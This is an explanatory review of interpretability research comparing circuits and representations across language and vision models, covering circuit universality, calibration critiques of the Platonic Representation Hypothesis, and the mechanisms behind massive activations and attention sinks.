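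The heads' positions were less consistent. In Pythia-14M, the strongest heads formed in layer 3 in some seeds and layer 4 in others. Attention to the previous token tended to peak in the middle layers, but there was little agreement between sizes. A researcher could use other runs to predict roughly when such a head will appear, but would still have to search for it.

In larger models, previous-token attention developed slightly earlier, rose more steeply and reached a higher peak. Part of this effect may come from the measure, which records only the highest-scoring head in each model. Pythia-410M has 384 heads and Pythia-70M has 48, so the top score would probably be higher in the larger model even if a typical head were no different. Trott also measured only where the heads attend, and did not ablate them to see what they do.

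One researcher distinguishes five ways in which circuits in different models can correspond. They may perform the same function, develop at the same time, occupy similar positions, relate to other components in the same way, or correspond to similar regions of weight space. In his view, only the first is strictly necessary for calling two circuits the same. The others are useful because each supports a different prediction about the next model.

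### The same task in three model families

Copying is a simple task with an obvious solution. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (Xu, 2026) tested Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE on four tasks that models could solve in more varied ways. The first, which Li and Subramani also used, is to complete sentences like the one about Mary and John with the name that appears only once. Earlier work on GPT-2 described a circuit for this task in which "name-mover" heads attend to the right name and "S-inhibition" heads attend to the repeated name and suppress it. Xu looked for heads with the same attention patterns in each model and ablated them as groups. The table shows the change in accuracy in percentage points.

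| Heads removed | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (accuracy) | 90.4% | 87.8% | 58.6% |
| Previous-token | −82 | +6 | +26 |
| Induction | −1 | −3 | −1 |
| Name-mover | +7 | −17 | −18 |
| S-inhibition | −33 | −32 | +1 |

All three models contain heads that look like name-movers, but removing them slightly helps Pythia and harms the other two. The heads in Pythia seem to read out an answer that earlier layers have already computed. Removing the S-inhibition heads in OLMoE hardly changes which name the model favors, though it reduces that name's lead. A researcher who identified heads only by their attention patterns would have found the same circuit in all three models and misjudged what it does.

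Numerical comparison also differed across the models. Given "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", a model should continue with a number above 32. Ablating five heads with an attention pattern suited to this task lowered accuracy by 69 points in Pythia, 5 in OLMoE and 1 in OLMo, while ablating random heads from the same layers had almost no effect. OLMoE depended most on its previous-token heads in this task and in two of the other three.

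Across the twelve combinations of task and model, no two shared both the most important group of heads and a similar effect size. That count overstates the disagreement, since nobody would expect two different tasks to match. Differences between models on the same task are better evidence against strong universality, but Xu tested only one training run of each model, so we can't tell whether Pythia differs more from OLMo than from a Pythia trained with a different seed.

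Other circuits do appear in more than one model family. Xu cites Gould and colleagues, who found "successor heads", which map an item in a sequence to the next one, in GPT-2, Pythia and several other models. Similar circuits are easier to find within a family. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Tigges and colleagues that followed the name task through Pythia models of up to 2.8 billion parameters. The algorithm stayed stable across sizes and during training, although the heads that carried it out changed.

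Agreement between sizes in one family helps predict that family's next model, but it is weak evidence of universality. Models in a family usually share their training text, tokeniser and most design choices, any of which could favour the same circuit. Pythia and OLMo differ in both data and design, so Xu's comparison can't separate the effects of the two. OLMo and OLMoE have similar data and differ mainly in OLMoE's experts, yet they solved the name task differently. To separate these effects, researchers could train two architectures on each of two datasets, with several seeds for each combination. If the circuit changed with the architecture or the dataset, the agreement within families would come from their shared design or data.

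### Different parts, same function

Some differences between circuits come from the search for them. Makou and colleagues showed this by searching each model for circuits several times. The models had to continue a repeated sequence of random words, and the researchers varied only how common the words were in the training text. They ran three searches for each of five conditions (four frequency bands and a mixed control) in each of five Pythia models, which produced 75 circuits.

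The search method ACDC starts with all the connections between a model's attention heads and MLP blocks. It tests each connection in turn by replacing its signal with the signal from a corrupted prompt, in which random words replace the repeated ones. If the output hardly changes, ACDC removes the connection. Because each removal affects later ones, small differences between inputs can determine which of two interchangeable routes ACDC keeps.

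The circuits for different bands had different connections, but so did circuits from repeated searches within one band. In Pythia-1.4B, two circuits from the same band shared 38.5% of their combined connections, and two from different bands shared 36.6%. To test whether the differences matter, Makou and colleagues started from the core shared by all five conditions and added the connections found for only one band. In Pythia-1.4B, this raised accuracy by 75.6 points on that band and by an average of 73.3 points on the others, a transfer of 97%. Adding the same number of random connections raised accuracy by only 1 point.

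| Model | Connections common to all conditions | Circuit accuracy kept by the common core | Transfer to other bands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 73.7% | 71% | 81.4% |
| Pythia-160M | 50.7% | 67% | 92.6% |
| Pythia-410M | 36.4% | 53% | 96.4% |
| Pythia-1B | 38.9% | 45% | 94.4% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 27.2% | 14% | 97.0% |

Circuits in larger models look more specialised when judged by their connections, but less specialised when judged by the transfer test. Larger models probably have more redundant routes, so repeated searches find fewer routes in common. The trend in the first column is not purely an effect of size, because Makou and colleagues chose the pruning threshold separately for each model. Pythia-1B also has far fewer layers and heads than Pythia-410M, despite having more parameters.

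The connections shared by the circuits in all five conditions keep only 14% of the accuracy in Pythia-1.4B, so this strict intersection is a poor guide to the mechanism. Connections that appeared in at least three conditions recovered nearly all of the accuracy in every model except the smallest, where the estimate was unreliable. This broader core contains most of the familiar copying components. In Pythia-1.4B, even the strict intersection includes all 25 heads with the attention pattern of an induction head.

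High transfer is informative only if the test can detect real differences, so Makou and colleagues trained small transformers either to copy from the prompt or to answer from a memorised table, depending on a cue at the start of the prompt. In six models, separate ablations confirmed that the two rules used different components, and connections specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other. The main result also held for subject-verb agreement, where transfer between bands of nouns was 94% to 99%.

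Before concluding that two models work differently, researchers should therefore check whether the models' circuits differ more than repeated circuits from the same model do. They also need to test only the connections they selected. Many studies keep every outgoing connection of a selected component, and this practice raised the apparent accuracy of the common core by 22 to 85 points in these models. Circuits made of whole components are also often not specific to a task.

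Redundancy alone doesn't easily explain Xu's results, because they come from ablations rather than overlap between diagrams. But Makou and colleagues' transfer test can't settle the question, since it works only within one model. Researchers can't move a connection between two Pythia heads into OLMo, because OLMo has different heads and a different activation space. Comparing functions across models requires a common set of parts.

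### Training one dictionary on two models

Cross-layer transcoders offer a way to build such a set. Unlike a sparse autoencoder, a transcoder predicts what an MLP block will output from what goes in, so its features describe steps of a computation. In the cross-layer version, as Barez and colleagues explain, features read from the residual stream at one layer can contribute to the MLP outputs at that layer and every later one:

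$$\hat m_{\ell'} = \sum_{\ell \le \ell'} W^{\ell \to \ell'} z_\ell.$$

Here $z_\ell$ lists the strengths of the features at layer $\ell$, $W^{\ell \to \ell'}$ holds their effects on layer $\ell'$, and $\hat m_{\ell'}$ is the predicted MLP output. Researchers can replace all the MLP blocks with these predictions and trace which features lead to an answer. To analyse a particular prompt, they add corrections for the transcoder's errors and keep the original attention patterns fixed, so the resulting circuit does not explain how the model computes those patterns.

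*Cross-Model Circuit Discovery* (Thasarathan, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) extended this method to pairs of large vision models. It trained one transcoder across the layers of both models, with objectives that reward using few features and reproducing the models' outputs. An earlier method, *Universal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), trained a single autoencoder to reconstruct activations across several models, but it compared concepts rather than circuits.

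For each class of image, such as rabbits, Thasarathan and colleagues pruned the circuits of a pair of models and kept the features that remained in both. These shared features, typically a few hundred per pair, produced 89% to 98% of the full circuits' classification accuracy in both models. Hundreds of other features were available to both models but remained in only one circuit, which suggests that the models weight the same concepts differently.

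Training one dictionary on both models could create some of this agreement. If one model recognises rabbits by their ears and the other by their fur, both detectors are active on most pictures of rabbits, so a dictionary that must use few features can represent both with a single one. That feature would appear in both circuits and help both models give the right answer, although the models detect different things. This risk is greatest for features close to the output, because both models are trained to produce the same label. The circuits could recover most of the accuracy in this case too, so that result doesn't show that the models share a computation.

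Separately trained dictionaries have the opposite problem, because differences in their random seeds can make two models look less alike than they are. If the same shared circuit appeared with both methods, neither error would be likely to explain it.

Two of Thasarathan and colleagues' results are evidence against the idea that joint training produces all the sharing. Some features are used by only one model's circuit, so the method does not force the circuits to use the same features. They also transferred a class from one model to another without training the second model further. This would be hard if the shared features had no common role, though transferring one class doesn't show that most shared features are genuine.

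A more direct check would use two networks known to compute their answers differently, on prompts where their answers agree. One network could copy the answer from the prompt, as in Makou and colleagues' control, while the other recalls it from memory. If a few hundred shared features from a jointly trained transcoder still explained nearly all of both networks' accuracy, the sharing would be an artefact of the transcoder.

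## Whether whole representations converge as models grow

To compare circuits, researchers first need parts that both models share, and how they build those parts can create or hide agreement. Comparing whole representations avoids this step. A layer's representation of an input is its complete list of activations. Researchers can't match two models' lists number by number, so they give both models the same inputs and check whether inputs that lie close together in one model also lie close together in the other.

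In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Huh, Cheung and colleagues claimed that as models grow larger and more capable, they become more alike in which inputs they represent as close together, even when one model has seen only images and the other only text. A photograph and its caption carry information about the same scene. They argued that if each model learns enough about which scenes occur, both will arrive at the same statistical model of reality. The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real objects.

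They also worked out what the shared representation would be for an idealised learner that is trained to recognise which observations occur together. The similarity between two events $a$ and $b$ would equal, up to a constant, their pointwise mutual information:

$$\log \frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)}.$$

If each event occurs in 10% of cases and both occur in 5%, they coincide five times as often as independent events would, and the value is $\log 5$.

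### The original argument and evidence

Huh and colleagues give three reasons to expect convergence. Every extra task rules out some representations, so fewer remain for a model that must do many tasks. Larger models can also express more functions, so if a best representation exists, two large models are more likely to find it than two small ones. Finally, deep networks tend towards simple solutions, which narrows the possibilities further. None of these reasons guarantees convergence, because several representations may be equally simple and serve all the tasks equally well. Huh and colleagues also acknowledge that some kinds of data lack information that others have; touch, for example, can convey an object's shape but not its colour.

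"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" first compared 78 vision models. Those that transferred well to new tasks had similar representations, while weaker models varied more. The paper then compared language models with vision models, using images and captions from Wikipedia. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its representations of the captions resembled vision models' representations of the images. Language models that aligned more closely with the vision model DINOv2 also did better on tests of common sense and school mathematics.

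Even a perfect match between models' representations would not show that the models represent reality. In *The Concept of Representation in ML*, Landau and Keren (2026) describe an internal state that is usually triggered by dogs but can also be triggered by a horse in poor light. Correlation alone can't settle whether the state represents dogs or something broader, and finding the same state in a second model doesn't help. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that models' representations align, but argues that they can't converge to a probability distribution over events because such a distribution is not a representation. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) finds no consensus on what the end point is. The claim that representations become more alike doesn't depend on what that end point is, and it is the part researchers can measure.

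### Neighbours and kernels

Huh and colleagues mainly used mutual nearest-neighbour overlap. For each of $n$ test items, they found its $k$ nearest neighbours in model A, $N_A(i)$, and in model B, $N_B(i)$, and calculated the average fraction in common:

$$\text{overlap} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{|N_A(i) \cap N_B(i)|}{k}.$$

The main alternative, centred kernel alignment (CKA), compares all pairs of items at once. Researchers subtract the average representation from each item's representation, then fill a table $K$, called a kernel, with the inner product of every pair. CKA measures how well the two models' tables match:

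$$\text{CKA} = \frac{\sum_{i,j} K^A_{ij} K^B_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{i,j} (K^A_{ij})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{i,j} (K^B_{ij})^2}}.$$

CKA equals 1 if one table is a positive multiple of the other. Rotating a representation or scaling it uniformly changes neither CKA nor distance-based neighbour overlap.

Nearest-neighbour overlap and CKA can disagree. Suppose two models each place six pictures along a line. Model A puts two dogs near 0, two cats near 1 and two cars near 10. Model B puts the dogs near 0, the cats near 9 and the cars near 10. Every picture has the same nearest neighbour in both models, so the overlap is 1 for $k=1$. But CKA is only about 0.42, because the cats are close to the dogs in A and close to the cars in B.

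### How wide and deep models score well by chance

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) argued in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that part of the apparent convergence comes from how similarity is measured. Two unrelated models can have a high CKA if they are wide enough, and larger models are usually wider.

The effect comes from the diagonal of the kernel, which holds each item's similarity to itself. Suppose both models have $d$ independent features with variance 1. Each diagonal entry is then about $d$, while the entries off the diagonal are positive or negative and typically have size $\sqrt d$. When we multiply two unrelated kernels entry by entry, the off-diagonal products roughly cancel, but the $n$ diagonal products add up to $nd^2$. The sum of squares in either kernel is about $nd^2 + n^2d$, so

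$$\text{chance CKA} \approx \frac{nd^2}{nd^2 + n^2d} = \frac{d}{n+d}.$$

With 1,024 test items, chance CKA, the score expected from two unrelated models, rises from 0.43 when both models have a width of 768 to 0.80 when both have a width of 4,096. If only one of them widens, it rises to about 0.59. Real features have unequal variances and are often correlated, so chance CKA depends on their effective dimension, which is small when a few directions carry most of the variance. A larger test set also lowers chance CKA. With 100,000 items, two unrelated models of width 4,096 would score only about 0.04.

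The inflation also affects models that have something in common. Gröger and colleagues prove that in a simple case with a fixed number of test items, CKA approaches 1 as width increases, whatever the true similarity. Neighbour overlap largely avoids this because its chance level, $k/(n-1)$ for $k$ neighbours and $n$ items, doesn't depend on width. With ten neighbours and 1,024 items, the chance level is just under 0.01.

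Depth also inflates the scores. Researchers seldom know which layers correspond, so they often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the highest score. Two 12-layer models give 144 comparisons, and two 48-layer models give 2,304. The highest of 2,304 chance scores will usually be higher than the highest of 144. This affects both measures, but the effect on neighbour overlap is small when there are many test items, because its chance scores then vary little.

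### Calibrating by shuffling

To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues randomly reassigned the captions to different images and recalculated the score a few hundred times. Shuffling keeps each model's width and the distances within its own representation, but removes any relationship between the two models. They took the 95th percentile of the resulting scores as a threshold $\tau$ and rescaled the real score $s$:

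$$s_{\text{cal}} = \max\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\,0\right).$$

A score of 0.60 with a threshold of 0.50 becomes 0.20. When the reported score was the best of many layer pairs, the threshold came from shuffling the captions in the same way at every layer and taking the best score again, so it included the advantage of choosing from many pairs.

They repeated the comparison on 204 pairs of vision and language models, using 1,024 Wikipedia images and captions. The table shows how strongly each score correlated with the language model's ability, before and after calibration. Unbiased CKA corrects for the diagonal.

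| Measure | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Unbiased CKA | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Neighbour overlap, $k=10$ | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Neighbour overlap, $k=100$ | 0.79 | 0.79 |

All 204 pairs were still more similar than chance on both CKA and neighbour overlap, so the dispute is about whether similarity increases with model size. Gröger and colleagues conclude that the global trend largely disappears, though a correlation of 0.45 is not negligible. Most pairs showed no significant similarity on a version of CKA that is sensitive only to very short distances. The models' representations therefore partly match in which items are close, but not in how close they are. Gröger and colleagues propose an Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, that networks converge to shared local neighbourhoods. It is weaker than the Platonic hypothesis, since models with the same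 full geometry would have the same neighbours.

### Larger test sets

The surviving neighbour trend was measured on only 1,024 items. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Back into Plato's Cave* that in a set that small, an item's ten nearest neighbours may not be very similar to it. They kept the same items as queries but searched for neighbours in much larger collections. The overlap between the ten nearest neighbours in DINOv2 and those in the language model OpenLLaMA fell from 0.135 in the original set to 0.008 among 15 million items. Overlap stayed stable when the number of neighbours grew with the collection, at 1% of its items.

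This is what would happen if the models shared only broad categories. Suppose the test set has 100 categories of 11 items each, and both models keep the categories apart but arrange the items inside them in unrelated ways. An item's ten nearest neighbours are then the rest of its category in both models, so the overlap is 1. With 11,000 items in each category, the overlap at $k=10$ falls to about 0.001, but at $k=10{,}000$ it is still about 0.91. The real models' overlap started at only 0.135, so even their nearest 1% of neighbours don't match perfectly.

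Koepke and colleagues conclude that image and text models share coarse categories but arrange items within them differently. A vision model might place a car next to others photographed from the same angle, while a language model places its caption next to captions about the same make of car. Stronger language models and richer captions did not produce agreement at this finer level. Overlap also fell when the researchers allowed an image to have several valid captions, or a caption to match several images.

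When they tested models on a million items instead of the original small set, a language model's ability was much less closely related to its alignment with DINOv2. Even on the small set, alignment levelled off among recent language models. So the increase in alignment that Huh and colleagues observed may have come mostly from models learning to agree about categories, which newer models have largely done.

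*From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar collapse but attributes at least part of it to keeping $k$ fixed while adding items, which compares the models over ever shorter distances. When a test set grew from 256 to 16,384 images, overlap at $k=10$ between vision and language models fell from 0.091 to 0.0085. Overlap between pairs of Pythia-410M models trained from different seeds hardly changed.

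The Pythia result shows that overlap can stay stable at every scale if two models match in fine detail. The fall in overlap between image and text models is therefore good evidence that they differ in detail, but it doesn't show whether that difference shrinks as models grow. To find out, researchers would have to measure how overlap changes with model size separately at several values of $k/n$.

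### Relations and distances

Gröger and colleagues' contrast between local and global similarity mixes two distinctions. Neighbour overlap is local and ignores exact distances, while CKA is global and depends on them. In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) separated the two distinctions by adding a global measure that ignores exact distances. They built a minimum spanning tree for each model, which is the set of links that connects all the items with the smallest total length, and counted the links that appeared in both trees.

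After calibration, this overlap generally grew with model capacity, as neighbour overlap did. You and colleagues then gave each shared link or neighbour a weight that depended on how well the models agreed about its length:

$$w = \exp\left(-\frac{|\log \tilde d_A - \log \tilde d_B|}{t}\right).$$

Here $\tilde d_A$ and $\tilde d_B$ are the lengths in the two models, each divided by a typical large distance in that model, and $t$ is the tolerance. If the lengths differ by 10%, the weight is 0.91 at $t=1$ but less than 0.0001 at $t=0.01$. The growth with capacity flattened for both neighbours and trees as they lowered the tolerance. They conclude that models converge on which items are related, both locally and globally, but much less on distances.

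The local half of that conclusion has better support than the global half. A minimum spanning tree always contains the link from each item to its nearest neighbour, so tree overlap partly repeats neighbour overlap at $k=1$. Shi and colleagues found that nearest-neighbour links made up about 88% of the links that vision and language models shared. The remaining links, which join separate clusters, matched more often than chance in nearly all pairs. Global convergence would show up in these remaining links, but the researchers could not establish that their overlap grew with model size.

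### A lattice of criteria

Shi and colleagues argue that these studies seem to conflict because they apply tests of different strength. They call one criterion stronger than another if every pair of models that passes the first also passes the second. For exact agreement, the main criteria run from strongest to weakest as follows:

1. The models agree on all distances.
2. They agree on all distances after uniform rescaling, which is what a CKA of 1 requires.
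3. They agree on the order of all distances, from the closest pair of items to the farthest.
4. They agree on every item's set of nearest neighbours.

If two representations agree on the order of distances, they also have the same spanning tree. But sharing a spanning tree doesn't guarantee sharing neighbour sets, or vice versa, so the criteria can't all be ranked from weakest to strongest. This arrangement is a lattice if any two criteria have a weakest criterion that implies both and a strongest one that both imply. The Platonic hypothesis is that representations converge by the strongest criterion, but the main evidence for it comes from some of the weakest.

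This order applies to exact agreement, but real models agree only partially. Two unrelated but very wide models can pass a lenient CKA test on a small sample and still share no more neighbours than expected by chance. Researchers therefore have to state the tolerance, number of items and choice of layers along with the measure.

The lattice suggests a simple way to reconcile the results. Two models might put all distances in the same order but stretch them differently, which would lower CKA and leave the neighbours unchanged. Shi and colleagues tested this on 136 vision–language pairs. After a linear fit between the two models' squared distances, a flexible curve that preserved their order explained only about 0.1% more of the mismatch in a typical pair. Real vision and language models therefore also order distances differently.

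### Did calibration remove a real trend?

Shi and colleagues' most important objection is to how Gröger and colleagues calibrated the best score over many layers. After shuffling, the highest CKA usually comes from the layers with the largest effective dimension, because their chance scores are highest. These may not be the layers where the real models are most alike.

Suppose a small language model's best CKA with a vision model is 0.50 and its threshold is 0.30, so its calibrated score is 0.29. A larger model's best CKA is 0.55, but another of its layers has a very high effective dimension and raises the threshold to 0.45, so its calibrated score is only 0.18. If the threshold for its best-matching layer alone were 0.30, the calibrated score would be 0.36. Shuffling can still show that two models are more alike than expected by chance, but it is less reliable for comparing models of different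 sizes when the reported score is a maximum over layers.

Shi and colleagues measured the effect in four families of language models. The table shows the average rank correlation between a language model's size and its best CKA with a range of vision models.

| Family | Parameters | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.56 to 7.1 billion | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 7 to 30 billion | 0.68 | −0.85 |
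| OpenLLaMA | 3 to 13 billion | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 70 million to 6.9 billion | 0.93 | 0.89 |

The trend persisted in Pythia, where raw CKA grew faster than the threshold. When the researchers instead compared fixed layers, at the middle or end of each model, calibration did not change the direction of the trend in any family. They conclude that global convergence remains an open question.

Their explanation is plausible but incomplete. They expected LLaMA-1's trend to keep its direction if they calibrated each pair of layers before choosing the best pair, but it still reversed. The comparison also includes only three sizes each of LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA, too few to establish a trend. Unbiased CKA has a chance level of zero at every layer, so calibration should hardly affect it. Shi and colleagues found that it hardly did within each family, but in Gröger and colleagues' results, unbiased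 CKA's correlation with ability fell from 0.65 to −0.01 after calibration. The difference may be partly because Gröger and colleagues pooled several families and ranked models by ability instead of size.

Clipping extreme activation values, a routine step in preparing the data, can matter even more. Huh and colleagues did this before scaling each representation to the same length. With clipping, BLOOMZ's middle layers became more similar to vision models as BLOOMZ grew, with trends of 0.70 for CKA and 0.84 for neighbour overlap. Without clipping, they became less similar, with trends of −1.00 and −0.92. The neighbour trend that remained after Gröger and colleagues' calibration can therefore depend on how researchers treat a few very large activations.

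### Convergence that depends on training

Training choices can also determine whether two models agree on distances. Shi and colleagues showed this with a linear autoencoder, which turns an input $x$ into features $Ex$ and rebuilds it as $WEx$. For any invertible matrix $V$, replacing $E$ with $VE$ and $W$ with $WV^{-1}$ leaves the output unchanged but can change the distances between features, so the task doesn't determine those distances.

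When they trained such networks by ordinary gradient descent from different seeds, none of the 48 pairs at any finite amount of data met a strict CKA criterion. With weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, pairs met it reliably from about 4,000 examples onwards. Weight decay therefore produced an agreement on distances that more data alone did not. If large models did converge on distances for this reason, the convergence would be an artefact of the training setup.

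The result only partly holds for more complex networks. In image classifiers trained on CIFAR-5M, weight decay again made the distances in the final features agree across seeds. But with 250,000 training images, the neighbours agreed reliably even without weight decay, which the researchers had not predicted.

### Which claims about growth still stand

The evidence that representations become more similar as models grow depends on the measure and setting. The best-supported claim is that more capable language models agree more with vision models about which 1% of items are closest to each item. This trend remained after calibration, but it levels off in recent models and, at least in BLOOMZ, depends on clipping. Agreement between spanning trees grows similarly, mostly because the trees contain the same nearest-neighbour links. Growth in CKA depends on the model family, layers and calibration.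 The evidence is weakest for growing agreement on exact distances, because the trend flattens as the test becomes stricter.

Even the best-supported claim is of little use to someone who wants to reuse one model's circuit diagram on another model. In Koepke and colleagues' comparison on the original test set, the two models shared an average of only 1.35 of an item's ten nearest neighbours. Models can also share neighbours while computing them with different features.

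A decisive test would hold the training data, objective and training method fixed within each family of image and language models. It would vary width and depth separately and use several seeds at each size. Earlier work found that networks trained in the same way agree on many statistics once they are wide enough, but did not compare image models with language models. Researchers would choose the layers and the treatment of extreme activations in advance, and use enough test items to keep the CKA expected by chance small. They would measure neighbour overlap at several fixed fractions of the test set, such as the nearest 1%, 0.1% and 0.01%.

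Comparing pairs of models that differ only in their random seed would show how much agreement is achievable at each size. If the overlap between image and language models rose towards that level at every fraction, the Aristotelian hypothesis would have strong support. If CKA at the chosen layers also rose in this way, the Platonic hypothesis would have strong support too. If the overlap rose only for the nearest 1%, larger models would be converging on categories but not on the details within them.

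## Massive activations and attention sinks

In language models, the extreme activation values that researchers clip before comparing representations occur in a few channels of the residual stream (fixed positions in its list of numbers) and on only a few tokens. These values, called massive activations, hardly change from one text to the next. By a common rule of thumb, an activation is massive if its magnitude exceeds 100 and is at least 1,000 times the median magnitude in its layer.

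The same tokens are often attention sinks, which draw a large share of a head's attention regardless of their meaning. The sink is usually the first token in the text. In *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) found that 78% of the heads in Llama 3.1 405B gave the first token at least 80% of their attention on average.

Both structures are very common. Gallego-Feliciano, McClendon and colleagues (2025), in *Hidden Dynamics of Massive Activations in Transformer Training*, followed massive activations through the training of nine Pythia models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters. The untrained models had none. After training, the largest activation was 3,200 times the median in the largest model and 83 times in the smallest, which is below the usual threshold but part of the same pattern. *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through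 Adversarial Robustness* (2026) reports them in vision transformers and even in image networks without attention. Massive activations and sinks would count as universal if recurrence were the only criterion, but researchers can remove either one by changing how they build or train a model, and the model still predicts text about as well.

### How a few huge values produce a sink

*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) traces the mechanism in seven models with 7 to 14 billion parameters from the Llama 2, Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 families. In each model, one or two early blocks write the huge values into certain channels of the residual stream. Later blocks typically add values 100 to 1,000 times smaller to those channels, so the huge values persist through the middle of the network. Near the end, one or more blocks cancel them by adding values of similar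 size and opposite sign. In Llama 2 7B, which has 64 blocks when attention and MLP blocks are counted separately, block 4 writes the values and block 62 cancels them.

The main source is an MLP block, also called a feed-forward block. In these models it multiplies two linear functions of its input $x$, after passing one of them through a smooth nonlinear function called SiLU:

$$F(x) = W_{\text{down}}\big(\mathrm{SiLU}(W_{\text{gate}}x) \odot W_{\text{up}}x\big).$$

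For the affected tokens, SiLU leaves its input almost unchanged, so the output is roughly quadratic in $x$. In each affected channel $k$, a single direction $s$ dominates:

$$F_k(x) \approx \lambda_k (s \cdot x)^2.$$

Doubling an input's component along $s$ therefore quadruples the output. The affected channels all have nearly the same $s$, which explains why they spike together and in fixed ratios. Sun and colleagues call the block a directional quadratic amplifier.

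The first token triggers the amplifier because of its position. It has no earlier tokens to attend to, so it attends only to itself in every head, and attention applies the same linear map to it in every text, pushing it towards $s$. In all seven models, more than 98% of the vocabulary produced massive activations in first position but rarely did so later. Full stops and line breaks can also trigger the amplifier, because they attend mainly to themselves in early layers.

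Before each block, these models apply RMSNorm, which rescales a token's list of $d$ activations to a standard length:

$$\tilde{x} = \sqrt{d}\,\frac{x}{\lVert x \rVert}.$$

Suppose $d = 4{,}096$, two channels hold 2,000 and 1,000, and the others hold values of about 1. The length of $x$ is about 2,237, so RMSNorm multiplies every value by $64/2{,}237 \approx 0.029$. The two large values become 57 and 29, and the rest shrink to about 0.03. After RMSNorm, another token with the same two large values would have almost the same vector, even if its other values were completely different.

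An attention head compares a query from the current token with a key from each token it can see. Since the spiking tokens have nearly the same key in every text, a head can learn queries that match that key, which lets it attend to these tokens in any text. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) found that the first token's value vector, the information a head copies from it, is unusually small, so a head that attends to the sink adds little to the residual stream.

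Experiments on trained models support a causal link. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (2026) changed one input channel of the block that produces massive activations in LLaMA-3.2-1B. The massive activations disappeared, and the first token's average share of attention in the next block fell from 0.89 to 0.46. But the heads in a trained model have already learned to use massive activations, so only training a new model can show whether sinks would form without them.

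### Retraining with one part changed

Sun and colleagues trained a Llama-style model with 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, then trained new versions with one setting changed at a time. The sink ratio in the table is the share of heads that give a sink a large part of their attention.

| Change | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
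| Extra normalisation after each block | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| DynamicTanh in place of RMSNorm | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |
| 8 dimensions per head, down from 128 | 11.3 | 4.1% | 291 |
| Training loss only at positions 1,024 to 4,096 | 10.1 | 13.0% | 38,470 |
| Input-dependent gate on each head | 10.1 | 6.4% | 186 |
| No weight decay | 10.4 | 33.8% | 12,275 |

The standard design normalises what goes into a block but not what comes out, so nothing limits the size of the values a block can add. Normalising the output as well reduced the largest activation by 86% and left the sink ratio almost unchanged. DynamicTanh, which squashes each channel separately so that a spike in one can't shrink the others, nearly eliminated massive activations but made sinks more common. The first token was still the sink, although the model had to distinguish it in some other way.

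Changing the context length had the opposite effect. When the researchers ignored prediction errors at the first thousand or so positions, the sink ratio fell from 46% to 13%, while the largest activation grew tenfold. They conclude that sinks mainly help heads ignore distant text when nearby words are enough, and that models learn this from short contexts. If their sink ratio counts only the first token, as such ratios usually do, some sinks may have moved to other tokens instead of disappearing.

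Smaller heads also had fewer sinks, as expected from the mechanism, because a head needs enough dimensions to keep the sink's key apart from the others. But shrinking the heads made predictions worse, and perplexity was 10.7 even with more heads to compensate.

A model can develop massive activations and attention sinks without the quadratic amplifier. When Sun and colleagues replaced each MLP block with a single linear layer, the largest activation was still 688 and the sink ratio was 58.9%. The amplifier lets Llama models produce very large values in one step, but a model without it can build up smaller spikes over several layers.

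Changing the normalisation or the context length thus each suppresses one phenomenon and leaves the other, without raising perplexity. Perplexity averages over ordinary text, so it could miss damage to a rarely needed ability, such as finding one fact in a very long document.

### Giving heads another way to do nothing

A standard head's attention weights add up to 1 because of the softmax function, so a head that finds nothing relevant must still attend to something. Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *From Attention to Activation*, removed this requirement by adding 1 to the denominator:

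$$\text{softmax-1}(x)_i = \frac{e^{x_i}}{1 + \sum_j e^{x_j}}.$$

If three tokens all score −5, ordinary softmax gives each a weight of one third. Softmax-1 gives each less than 0.01, so the head contributes almost nothing. In GPT-2-style models with 130 million parameters, switching to softmax-1 cut the first token's share of all attention from 46% to 4% without harming performance.

The first token is special only because every later token can attend to it. When Kaul and colleagues let the first ten tokens all attend to one another, the fifth became the attention sink.

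A gate, which multiplies a head's output by a number between 0 and 1, gives the head another way to switch off. In Sun and colleagues' experiments, a gate calculated from the current token's representation reduced the sink ratio to 6.4%, while a gate with the same setting for every input left it at 41.3%. Apparently, heads must be able to switch off for some inputs and not others, and sinks make this possible when no gate does.

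The type of gate also matters. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) cites an experiment in which a gate applied earlier, just after the value projection, cut the largest activation from 1,053 to 125 but left about 30% of attention on the first token.

*Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) gives a mathematical version of the argument, using a task in which the model must act only when a trigger token appears. A single layer of softmax attention can solve the task accurately only if it forms a sink at every position except the trigger's, and a deeper softmax model must form one at some position. ReLU attention can solve the same task without a sink, so the requirement comes from softmax, not the task.

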